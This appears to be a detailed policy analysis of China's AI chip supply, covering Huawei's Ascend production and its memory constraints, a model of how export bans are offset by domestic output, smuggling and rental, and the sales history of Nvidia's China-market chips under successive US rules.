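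Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last few months of 2024, and assumes that 80 per cent went to Huawei. Huawei's share would be about 166 million gigabytes. The 910B and 910C chips it made by the end of 2025 used about 122 million, including chips lost in packaging. The remaining 45 million were enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled HBM was enough for another 150,000 chips, but calls this figure highly speculative. It inferred the amount from unexplained rises in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung's memory.

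China's main hope for replacing this supply is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), its largest maker of ordinary computer memory. CXMT had 10 per cent of the world's revenue from ordinary memory in the second quarter of 2026, but HBM is much harder for it to make. In late October it was planning to start limited production of HBM3E, a type of HBM, within two months, although only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips worked, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. These figures come from unnamed sources in *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. One source said that in tests the memory performed more like HBM3, the previous generation. Samsung was already selling HBM4, the generation after HBM3E.

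CXMT has reportedly begun risk production of HBM3E, a type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Risk production is a trial run before a manufacturer knows that the process is reliable. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the Beijing company Cambricon are testing CXMT's memory and could put it in commercial products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Downing (2026) reported in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that, as late as 25 November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume and Huawei had not named the maker of the memory in its new chips.

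### Packaging

Packaging is the part of the chip supply chain where China is strongest. For decades, foreign companies have sent chips to Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for assembly, and much of the packaging equipment is outside the export controls.

Huawei's chips will get harder to make. The company plans to double their performance in each of the next two generations, a fourfold gain by the Ascend 970 in 2028. A 20 per cent gain in transistor density provides only a factor of 1.2, so the remaining factor of about 3.3 has to come from larger dies, more dies in each package and better designs. Each additional die increases the risk of ruining an expensive package during assembly. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but the first AI chip to use it is not due until 2030.

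### How the limit has moved

Before the HBM controls, logic dies were probably the scarcest part. Korean companies could sell HBM to most Chinese buyers without a licence. Huawei had been under separate American restrictions since 2019, but Epoch AI assumes that it got most of the HBM China stockpiled. Foundries abroad needed a licence to make advanced AI chips for any Chinese company, so Huawei got many of its dies through Sophgo.

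The 2025 figures support the same conclusion. If Huawei ended the year with enough HBM for 430,000 more 910Cs, a shortage of HBM did not limit its output to 800,000 chips. Logic dies or packaging may have been the limit, or Huawei may have saved some memory for 2026 because it knew it could not easily buy more.

China's stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) runs out in 2026, and HBM becomes the limit on chip production. Epoch AI expects HBM to remain the limit through 2028, though the weak performance of each chip will matter more as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands. It also says logic dies or packaging might run short first, in which case its forecasts would be too high.

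### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's production by adding up what each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM, probably from CXMT | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung stockpile, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | about 120,000 |
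| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | about 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

Epoch AI gives only the total in H100-equivalents. The last column splits that total by chip, counting each Ascend 950 as 0.505 of an H100 (1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion), which leaves about 0.79 for each 910C.

Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, while Huawei sold 800,000. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million in 2026. Those chips are far more powerful than Huawei's and add up to 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's share of computing power is therefore 3.8 per cent, or up to 6 per cent within Epoch AI's margin of error.

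The 950PR and 950DT have the same logic dies but different memory. A trained model runs in two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. In decode, it generates the answer piece by piece and has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly. Huawei built the 950PR for prefill, and it reads 1.6 trillion bytes a second, half as much as the 910C. The 950DT reads 4 trillion, so it is better for decode and for training. Huawei describes the memory in both as its own kind of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's is closer to the memory in phones and laptops, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows it too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

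Epoch AI's estimate is partly based on Huawei's plans, because the figure for the 950PR comes from press reports of what Huawei intends to ship. The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but this is not really independent evidence if the press reports and the Journal both relied on people close to the company.

Huawei's public statements suggest that it has produced the 910C in large numbers. Huawei reported in *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) that customers had installed more than 1,000 of its Atlas 900 A3 systems by September 2026. Each system can hold 384 of the chips, so full systems would contain at least 384,000. Epoch AI's modeled total is about a million 910Cs by the end of 2026.

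The numbers for the 950 look less certain. Huxiu's *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线，昇腾芯片中国市场占有率超英伟达* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September that the volume of 950PRs on the market was not yet large. He said customers were still testing the 950DT, which would be available in quantity around the end of the year or early in 2027. Huawei's announcement, however, described large systems of 950 chips as already in wide commercial use. If all 320,000 of the 950DTs were delayed until 2027, Huawei would make about 720,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 3.1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

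Even the lower figure is large compared with the Chinese market before the rules. ChinaTalk estimates that all the A100s China bought in the roughly two years before October 2022 were equivalent to about 62,000 H100s.

### What Chinese memory alone would allow

Only about 120,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents in the table use HBM made in China. That is about 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI also projected how many chips Huawei could make in later years if it had no other source of memory:

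| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's wafers for HBM, per month, at year end | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | 73 times | not given | 11 times |
| Nvidia's lead in arithmetic speed per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | not given | 9 times |
| Nvidia's lead in total computing power | about 200 times | not given | about 100 times |

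The wafer figures are SemiAnalysis's forecasts. Huawei's share falls because Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others will want memory for their own chips. Epoch AI allowed five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, and assumed that CXMT reaches each year's figure only in December. Together these assumptions cut the 2026 estimate by three quarters.

On this projection, Huawei makes just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's output is 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's. China gets more memory over the period, but Nvidia's lead increasingly comes from having much more computing power per gigabyte. Huawei could use more logic dies per gigabyte, but then SMIC's output of dies might become the limit.

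The 1 per cent is a low estimate of what Huawei will produce, because it leaves out every other source of memory. Those sources provide about six-sevenths of Huawei's computing power in 2026. One of them, the stockpile, will soon run out, but Huawei can keep buying smuggled HBM or making chips like the 950PR. Epoch AI thinks the specifications Huawei has published for later chips suggest that it plans to return to HBM, though that could change if the shortage lasts.

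Large-scale memory smuggling would substantially increase Huawei's output. In 2028, if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied to it, it could make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI considers this implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion.

The outlook for 2030 is better for China but much less certain. In an optimistic case, Chinese companies would process 2 million memory wafers a month and devote 30 per cent of them to HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. By comparison, Nvidia is likely to make nearly 100 million in 2028.

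### All Chinese makers against all American ones

IFP estimated in December 2025 that China's total output of AI chips would be 1 to 4 per cent of American production in 2025 and 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone is almost 4 per cent, but the two estimates measure different things.

IFP compares all Chinese companies with all American ones. Epoch AI assumes in its model that Huawei makes about 80 per cent of China's AI computing power, which would put the Chinese total for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The American total is larger than Nvidia's because Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips too. If, for illustration, Nvidia made two-thirds of American computing power, the American total would be about 35 million H100-equivalents, and China's share would be 3.2 per cent.

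Most of the remaining difference probably comes from memory. IFP based its estimate on how many logic dies and how much HBM Chinese factories can make, so it presumably excludes Huawei's stock of foreign memory. Without stockpiled and smuggled HBM, Epoch AI's table leaves about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei. If Huawei's share is still 80 per cent, the total for all Chinese companies is 625,000, which is 1.8 per cent of the illustrative American total and within IFP's range.

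Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American computing power also depend on number format. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 does 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 13,500 trillion 4-bit ones. Multiplied by bit length, the way BIS measures speed, these speeds come to 36,000 in the 8-bit format and 54,000 in the 4-bit one. Huawei's 950 scores 8,000 in both, so using the 4-bit figures raises Nvidia's measured speed relative to Huawei's by 50%. IFP calculated that, with no imports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if developers used 8-bit arithmetic, and 49 times as much if they could make full use of the 4-bit format.

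IFP's estimate also depends on the United States and its allies keeping their controls on chipmaking machines and tightening them.

### What the price rises show

In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for an Ascend 950DT card, 20 to 50 per cent more than two months earlier, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 per cent, and the smaller companies MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had made similar increases. Among chips already on the market, the 910C had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000, and the 950PR from about 60,000 to more than 80,000.

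Xu told reporters that Huawei lacked the capacity to satisfy even Chinese demand and so would not expand abroad on a large scale, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. He had an interest in making Huawei's products sound popular, but other companies behaved as if chips were scarce. Iluvatar doubled its deliveries for the year to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to 100,000 chips, and gave ByteDance some chips it had set aside for its own use. CXMT's decision to start producing HBM when most of it fails also makes sense only if customers are desperate for memory.

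Prices have risen partly because the Chinese government presses companies to replace Nvidia's products with Chinese ones. But this demand pushes prices up so steeply only because supply cannot keep up.

The Reuters report, which relies on unnamed sources, links the price rises to the cost of memory, but that seems to be at most part of the explanation. The price of a 950DT went up by roughly $6,000 to $12,000 in two months, at The Standard's exchange rate of about $37,000 for 250,000 yuan. The larger version holds 144 gigabytes, so memory would have had to go up by $43 to $87 a gigabyte to account for the whole increase. Epoch AI's deliberately low figure for the full price of smuggled HBM is $15 a gigabyte. Huawei is probably also charging more because buyers have few alternatives.

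It is harder to say how much of the shortage the American controls have caused, because HBM is scarce everywhere. Even Nvidia, its largest buyer, is considering less memory for some future chips, and Xu said that China's bottleneck was basically the same as the rest of the world's. But Chinese companies typically pay several times as much for HBM on the grey market as other buyers do, according to The Standard's sources. If the controls had no effect, the prices would be about the same. This premium is the best evidence in the price data that the controls restrict supply. Without the controls, Chinese companies would still face a shortage, but they could bid for Korean memory at the world price, and some of what they bought would otherwise have gone to Nvidia and other buyers.

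The new prices also weaken one of the better arguments for Huawei's chips, their memory speed per dollar. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. It also has half the memory speed, so the two would be equal on this measure. At $37,000, the 950DT offers only a little over half as much memory speed per dollar as the B300. Chinese companies may pay this anyway, because they cannot legally buy the B300. Xu expects the worldwide shortage to end in about 2029, and the Chinese one somewhat later.

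## If home production is limited, what should a ban on imports do to total supply?

Chinese AI developers can buy foreign chips legally, buy chips made in China, buy smuggled chips, or rent chips in data centres abroad. A ban on sales directly cuts only the legal imports. Its effect on total computing power depends on how much the other three sources grow in response, which depends largely on whether Chinese factories can make more chips than they already do.

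### The supply sum and the offset

The computing power that Chinese developers gain in a year is

S = L + D + M + R

L is legal imports, D is domestic production, M is smuggled chips and R is extra capacity rented abroad, all in H100-equivalents. The same sum gives the stock on a given date if every term is a stock.

Suppose a ban cuts legal imports by X. The offset, a, is the share of X that the other sources make up:

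a = (rise in D + rise in M + rise in R) ÷ X

Total supply then falls by X(1 − a). If a is 0, China loses the full amount. If a is 1, the ban has no effect on the total, and if a is above 1, China has more computing power than it would have had without the ban.

Each rise is measured against what would have happened without the ban, not against the previous year. If Huawei doubles its output in a year but would have done so without the ban, the offset is zero. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the ban, so every estimate of a depends on a guess about it.

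X covers only sales that would otherwise have gone through. The United States licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 in 2026, but the Chinese government restricted them, according to an August Nvidia filing described in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). If Beijing blocks a purchase that Washington would allow, an American ban on that purchase does not reduce China's supply.

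Enforcement also changes the offset. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require foreign companies that rent out AI chips to use software that checks the chips' identity and location, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). If this works, M and R will respond less to a ban.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical country, developers would gain 1 million H100-equivalents in a year without a ban. The ban removes 500,000 of their 600,000 legal imports, leaving only weaker chips to import legally. The table shows the effect, in thousands of H100-equivalents, in two cases. Home factories are either already at their limit, or could make 700,000 but have orders for only 300,000.

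| | No ban | Ban, factories full | Ban, factories partly idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 600 | 100 | 100 |
| Domestic production | 300 | 300 | 700 |
| Smuggled | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Rented abroad | 100 | 170 | 130 |
| Total | 1,000 | 650 | 950 |
| Offset | | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If domestic factories are already running at full capacity, only smuggling and renting can grow. They replace 150,000 of the 500,000 chips lost to the ban, and total supply falls by 35 per cent. If the factories are partly idle, buyers switch to domestic chips, fewer buy from smugglers, and total supply falls by only 5 per cent.

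Domestic chips may also replace fewer imports than their rated speed suggests. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100, but DeepSeek researchers found that it achieves only 60 per cent of the H100's performance, according to Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. If the 400,000 extra domestic units were 910Cs, they would do the work of about 300,000, and the offset would fall from 0.9 to 0.7.

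The example also shows why market shares are a poor guide. With full factories, domestic chips rise from 30 to 46 per cent of the country's new computing power, although the factories make no extra chips. Huang put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 50 per cent in May 2025 and later at zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*. Both figures are compatible with a large or a small offset. The zero also cannot include smuggled chips. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he believed computers with Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China.

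### How to tell which case applies

A ban sends more orders to domestic chipmakers whether or not their factories are full, so a surge in orders is weak evidence that they can make more chips, and deliveries are a better guide. A factory with spare capacity can fill new orders within about five months, the time Epoch AI allows between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, so prices would rise only briefly. If the factories are full, waiting lists grow, chipmakers ration their chips, and prices rise until enough buyers give up. Smugglers could also charge far more than the normal price.

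Huawei raised its prices in 2026 and admitted that it cannot meet Chinese demand, which suggests that factories are running at full capacity. The worldwide memory shortage probably caused part of the price increase, though.

An idle production line doesn't necessarily mean a country could make more chips, because the line may be idle for lack of a part. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's most advanced lines could process 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Its baseline forecast for Huawei's AI chips needs at most 20,000 a month. On these figures, SMIC could make far more logic dies for Huawei by taking capacity from other products, such as phone chips. But if Huawei has no memory to go with the extra dies, they add nothing to D, and China is in the same position as a country whose factories are full.

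Huang disagrees about memory. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that China had plenty of logic dies and HBM2, an older type of high-bandwidth memory. Patel replied that HBM2 might be almost ten times slower than the newest kind. Huang answered that Huawei, as a networking company, could link more chips together. That helps with speed, but it takes more chips and memory to do the same work.

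### A limit this year may not be a limit later

Factories that are at full capacity this year can expand if someone funds it. If a ban leads to that funding through the import substitution that Khan and Flynn warned about, home production could offset little of the lost imports at first and more over time.

Suppose the ban in the example lasts eight years and smuggling and renting replace 150,000 units every year. Suppose also that it leads the factories to add 100,000 units a year of output, beyond what they would have added anyway, starting in the second year. In thousands of H100-equivalents, the result is:

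| Year | Extra home output | Change in that year's supply | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −350 | −350 |
| 2 | 100 | −250 | −600 |
| 3 | 200 | −150 | −750 |
| 4 | 300 | −50 | −800 |
| 5 | 400 | +50 | −750 |
| 6 | 500 | +150 | −600 |
| 7 | 600 | +250 | −350 |
| 8 | 700 | +350 | 0 |

The ban starts to raise yearly supply in year five, but the country does not recover everything it lost until the end of year eight. According to IFP, developers have used each recent generation of chips to train leading models for about four years on average. If only chips from the latest four years count, the country catches up sooner, at the end of year six, because the chips it missed at the start would have been obsolete by then.

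The example favours the idea that a ban eventually backfires, because it holds the lost imports at 500,000 a year. Nvidia makes more chips, and faster ones, every year. If the lost imports grew by 40 per cent a year, with smuggling and renting still replacing 30 per cent of them, the yearly loss would grow instead of shrinking. To catch up, extra domestic output would have to grow faster than the imports it replaces. IFP expected American output of AI chips to almost double in 2026.

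The later gain also depends on the ban causing investment that would not have happened otherwise. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Huawei's 7-nanometre phone chip had increased concern that the controls were speeding up China's move towards its own supply of AI chips. Others pointed out that China had been working towards independence long before October 2022, so its government might have paid for the factories anyway.

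Chinese chipmakers must also be able to spend the money on more capacity. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) found that most Chinese buyers could still get some deep ultraviolet lithography machines good enough for 7-nanometre dies, including one made by ASML. It proposed banning these sales as well, and cited an analyst who thought China was unlikely to make much progress on building its own machines of this kind within ten years. If the United States and its allies banned those sales, extra orders would raise Chinese output much less, as Khan and Flynn had argued.

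Finally, it matters when the computing power arrives. McGuire estimated that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than it could make for itself in any year until 2028 or 2029. For a developer who believes the next few years will decide who leads in AI, getting the same number of chips in 2030 would not make up for the loss.

### The two sides

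IFP argued in December 2025 that American sales would "add to China's total compute, not substitute for domestic production". Chinese factories cannot meet demand, so Huawei can still sell its chips when a company buys an H200 instead. In the sum, lifting the ban raises L and leaves D almost unchanged.

IFP also argues that even if China's chip factories had spare capacity, Huawei would keep its market and its reason to invest, whatever chip sales the US allowed. The Chinese government can guarantee customers for domestic chips by ordering state bodies to buy them and by keeping foreign chips out of critical infrastructure. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar case. According to The Korea Times, he wrote in January that China would build its own chip industry "one way or another", and that American sales would only give it a boost in the meantime.

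Huang argues that a ban gives Huawei the market. When Patel asked why China would want Nvidia's chips if it could manage without them, Huang replied, "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have." He said China has excess chipmaking capacity and fully powered data centres standing empty, so it can make up for slower chips by using more of them. He also said that forcing Nvidia out had "accelerated their chip industry".

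Huang also worries about software. He estimates that half of the world's AI developers are in China. If they write their models for Huawei's chips and give the models away, he expects customers in the Middle East, Africa and elsewhere to find that the models run best on Chinese hardware. IFP considered a version of this argument, that a total ban might push the best Chinese AI companies to improve Huawei's software, and replied that this was already happening. The Chinese government had made DeepSeek work with Huawei's chips, and DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run as a result. Better software would also be of little use without enough chips.

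Both men have something to gain. Nvidia would sell more chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.

Huang and IFP also disagree less about supply than they seem to. Patel pressed Huang on whether Huawei would "exactly" replace the missing chips, and Huang said that Chinese companies would use twice as many. That is possible only if Huawei can make twice as many, as in the example with partly idle factories. But later in the interview Huang accepted that selling to China meant sending it computing power, and asked "So what?" He is mainly concerned with which company's chips developers use, while IFP is mainly concerned with how much computing power China has. If China's factories are already running at full capacity, a ban can cut its supply and still leave Huawei with most of the market, so both could be right.

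They disagree more clearly about whether extra computing power matters. Huang said China already had more than enough to train a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Patel answered that no amount is enough, because more computing power means a better model and more copies of it running at once.

In October 2025, IFP expected Chinese limits on imports of Nvidia's chips to be brief or to shrink, and in December it expected strong demand for the H200. China's government later restricted the H200 as well. This does not affect IFP's point about full factories, but it means that US permission to sell chips does not guarantee sales.

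### Chips that other buyers lose

Selling chips to China may leave fewer for other buyers. The H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips use the same type of high-bandwidth memory, similar packaging and closely related TSMC processes. When these are scarce, Nvidia has to make fewer Blackwells for everyone else if it makes more H200s for China. A wafer of Blackwells also provides more computing power than a wafer of H200s, according to IFP, so making H200s instead would reduce the world's total computing power.

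In October 2025, IFP estimated the effect for the B30A, a proposed half-size Blackwell chip for China that the Trump administration decided not to allow. The table shows the estimated ratio of new US computing power to new Chinese computing power in 2026.

| China's purchases | If chipmakers can expand output | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no smuggling | 31 | 31 |
| Smuggled chips only | 11.7 | 11.2 |
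| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Large sales by all American chip companies | 1.6 | 0.9 |

In the 45 per cent row, China gets the same number of chips in both columns. The ratio falls because American buyers get about 28 per cent fewer when output is fixed. A shortage at the foundries therefore reduces the American lead without changing China's total. IFP also assumes that Chinese factories make the same amount in every row, so the table cannot show whether sales displace domestic production.

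The US government has written this concern into its rules. Since January 2026, companies that want to sell H200s to China must show that the sales will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), they must also certify that no order from a US customer for use in the United States will be delayed. That certification does not cover customers in Europe or Asia.

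Conversely, a ban frees capacity for other buyers, including data-centre companies in Southeast Asia. If Chinese developers rent some of the resulting chips, China recovers part of the lost supply through R.

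## What happened to legal sales each time Washington changed the rules?

Legal imports are the easiest of China's sources of computing power to count. Nvidia and AMD publish accounts, and since October 2022 they have designed most of the AI chips they sell in China for that market alone. ChinaTalk estimated how many of each chip Chinese customers bought, relying mainly on Epoch AI's data:

| Chip | On sale in China | Units | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
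|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | before October 2022 | 3,000 | 0.19 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | after October 2023, to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | after October 2023 | 32,500 | 0.66 | 21,500 |

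ChinaTalk's total is about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 395,000 to 570,000. It covers everything China bought over about five years, including chips that have since failed.

The figure for the MI308X, 0.66 of an H100, looks too high. It implies a TPP of about 10,500, more than twice the 4,800 at which BIS normally refused a licence, yet AMD sold the chip as its counterpart to the H20. Even at a TPP of 4,800, the 32,500 chips would come to less than 10,000 H100-equivalents. The difference between the two estimates is well within the margin of error for the total.

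### Slower links: the A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule restricted a fast chip only if its links to other chips were also fast, so Nvidia offered the A800 and H800 in China in place of the A100 and H100. The new chips did arithmetic about as fast as the originals, but Nvidia reduced their link speed to 400 gigabytes a second, from 600 for the A100 and 900 for the H100.

How much the H800's slower links reduce training speed depends on how long a chip spends waiting for data from other chips. If an H100 spends 90 per cent of a training run calculating and 10 per cent waiting on its links, an H800 needs 2.25 times as long for the waiting part. The run then takes 90 + 22.5 = 112.5 units of time instead of 100, so training speed falls by 11 per cent. Engineers can recover some of that speed by having the chip calculate while data is in transit. The H100-equivalent leaves out link speed, so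 an H800 counts as a full H100.

In the year after the rule, Chinese customers legally bought about 237,000 of the two chips, or 155,000 H100-equivalents. That was five times the average of about 31,000 H100-equivalents a year over the previous two years. Most of the growth probably came from the worldwide rush for AI chips set off by ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The H800 was also much faster than anything China could buy earlier.

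Without the rule, though, Chinese companies would probably have bought H100s, which have the same peak arithmetic speed as the H800s they bought instead. The rule reduced the performance of their largest training runs by perhaps a tenth and otherwise had very little effect.

### The H20: slow arithmetic, fast memory

BIS's October 2023 limits caught the A800 and H800, so Nvidia replaced them with the H20. It has a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which Nvidia would have had to notify BIS. But the limits did not cover memory. Nvidia gave the H20 more memory than the H100, and faster memory too:

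| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations a second (trillion) | 1,979 | 296 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 |
| Bytes read from memory a second (trillion) | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Operations possible per byte read | 590 | 74 |

Training takes a great deal of arithmetic, which the H20 does slowly. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would finish a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 12 days, while 10,000 H20s would take 78 days. A developer could match the H100s with 67,000 H20s, but would have to house, power and connect nearly seven times as many chips, and the chips would spend more of their time exchanging data.

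Running a finished model is different, because the chip has to read the parameters from memory again for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each fits in the memory of either chip. Writing one answer at a time, an H100 can read those parameters 48 times a second and so produce 48 tokens, while an H20 can produce 57. Each token takes only about two operations per parameter, so the H20 uses less than 3 per cent of its calculating speed, and the H100's higher calculating speed gives it no advantage here.

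The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many people at once, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for a whole group of answers. In this example, the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic speed at about 37 simultaneous answers and the H100 at about 295. Long conversations favour the H20 again, because the chip must also read a separate record of each conversation from memory. But the H20 is much slower at processing a long request before it starts to answer. ChinaTalk calls the H20 "arguably more powerful than the H100" for running models, which seems right for some uses and wrong for others.

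The 1.5 million H20 chips China purchased had the combined arithmetic speed of 224,000 H100s but the combined memory speed of about 1.8 million, so how much computing power it bought depends on the measure.

China gained about 150,000 H100-equivalents a year from the H20 during the year and a half that Nvidia sold it freely, roughly as many as it had gained from the A800 and H800 in one year. But it paid much more. Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China doubled in the year to January 2025, although that includes other products and chips for use abroad. A module of eight H20s cost about 1.2 million yuan ($172,000), according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, which cites Reuters. Nvidia later planned to charge about 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s. At those prices, H20s cost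 about five times as much as H200s for the same calculating speed.

The 2023 rule did much more than the 2022 rule to limit legal supply. The arithmetic capacity of the chips sold legally to China stopped growing while Nvidia's total revenue was doubling. But the rule left Chinese companies well supplied with chips for running models, which became more important as the number of users grew.

### The April 2025 ban

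Chinese companies, led by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, rushed to buy H20s in early 2025, spending over $16 billion on them in the first three months. *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* (Shilov, 2025) takes this figure from a Reuters summary of a report in The Information. Shilov thinks the companies were trying to get ahead of the Biden administration's worldwide licensing rule, due in May.

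When the Trump administration imposed its licence requirement on the H20 in April, Nvidia had already made or ordered large numbers of a chip that few customers elsewhere wanted. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus H20 stock and purchase commitments, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025).

Nvidia probably never delivered most of the $16 billion in orders. Its H20 revenue fell by about $4 billion between the quarter that ended in April and the one that ended in July, according to VectorShift's summary of an earnings call. Since Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the later quarter, it must have sold about $4 billion worth there in the earlier one. That leaves up to $12 billion in undelivered orders, enough to buy about 560,000 H20s at the module price of about $21,500 a chip.

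Those missing chips equaled about 84,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, but about 670,000 in memory speed. If these rough numbers are right, the ban hurt companies that wanted to run models for many customers far more than those that wanted to train models. The figures may overstate the loss, because customers who fear a shortage often order more than they need.

The rush also makes sales before and after a ban harder to compare. Early in 2025, companies bought some chips that they would otherwise have bought later in the year, so supply to data centres fell more gradually than sales did. ChinaTalk thinks the loss of the H20 also gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from smugglers.

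### Licences without sales

The ban lasted about three months. The US government began issuing H20 licences in July 2025, and some of Nvidia's Chinese customers received them, according to Fortune (2025). In August the administration said Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if the government got 15 per cent of the proceeds. Later that month, Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the government had published no regulation to put this into effect.

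Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter that ended in July, though it sold some of its inventory elsewhere. It told investors that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if the political problems eased, but it sold about $50 million. According to VectorShift, the company said large orders never came because of geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China.

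By then the Chinese government was discouraging purchases. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, had issued guidance against the H20, and in September 2025 it told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. The regulator's aim was to reduce reliance on American technology, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*, which relies on the Financial Times. Chinese authorities had also just accused Nvidia of breaking competition law when it bought the networking company Mellanox.

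H20 sales did not recover once licences arrived, even though Chinese companies had tried to buy billions of dollars' worth of the chip in the spring. This suggests that American permission was not the only obstacle. Competition may explain some of the drop, since Huawei was selling more chips by then. But the H20 was still one of the better chips a Chinese company could legally buy for running models, and competition alone seems unlikely to have cut sales from about $4 billion a quarter to $50 million.

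### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

President Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). This was a much larger concession than allowing H20 sales. The H200 has more than six times the H20's arithmetic speed and also has fast memory, which makes it good for both training and running models. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits, although the company had asked to sell them too.

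The 25 per cent charge is an import duty. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia has to bring each chip to the United States, pay the duty and send it on to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government chose an import duty.

The route is also a result of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. It moved chips like the H200 to case-by-case review only when sellers export them from the United States to customers in China or Macau. If Nvidia applied to ship the same chip directly from Taiwan, BIS would still normally refuse, as it does for sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad.

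The seller has to meet several conditions:

- **Performance.** The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and read less than 6,500 gigabytes a second from memory. The H200 has a TPP of about 16,000, and AMD's MI325X also qualifies. Even half of a B300, which scores 54,000, would be too fast.
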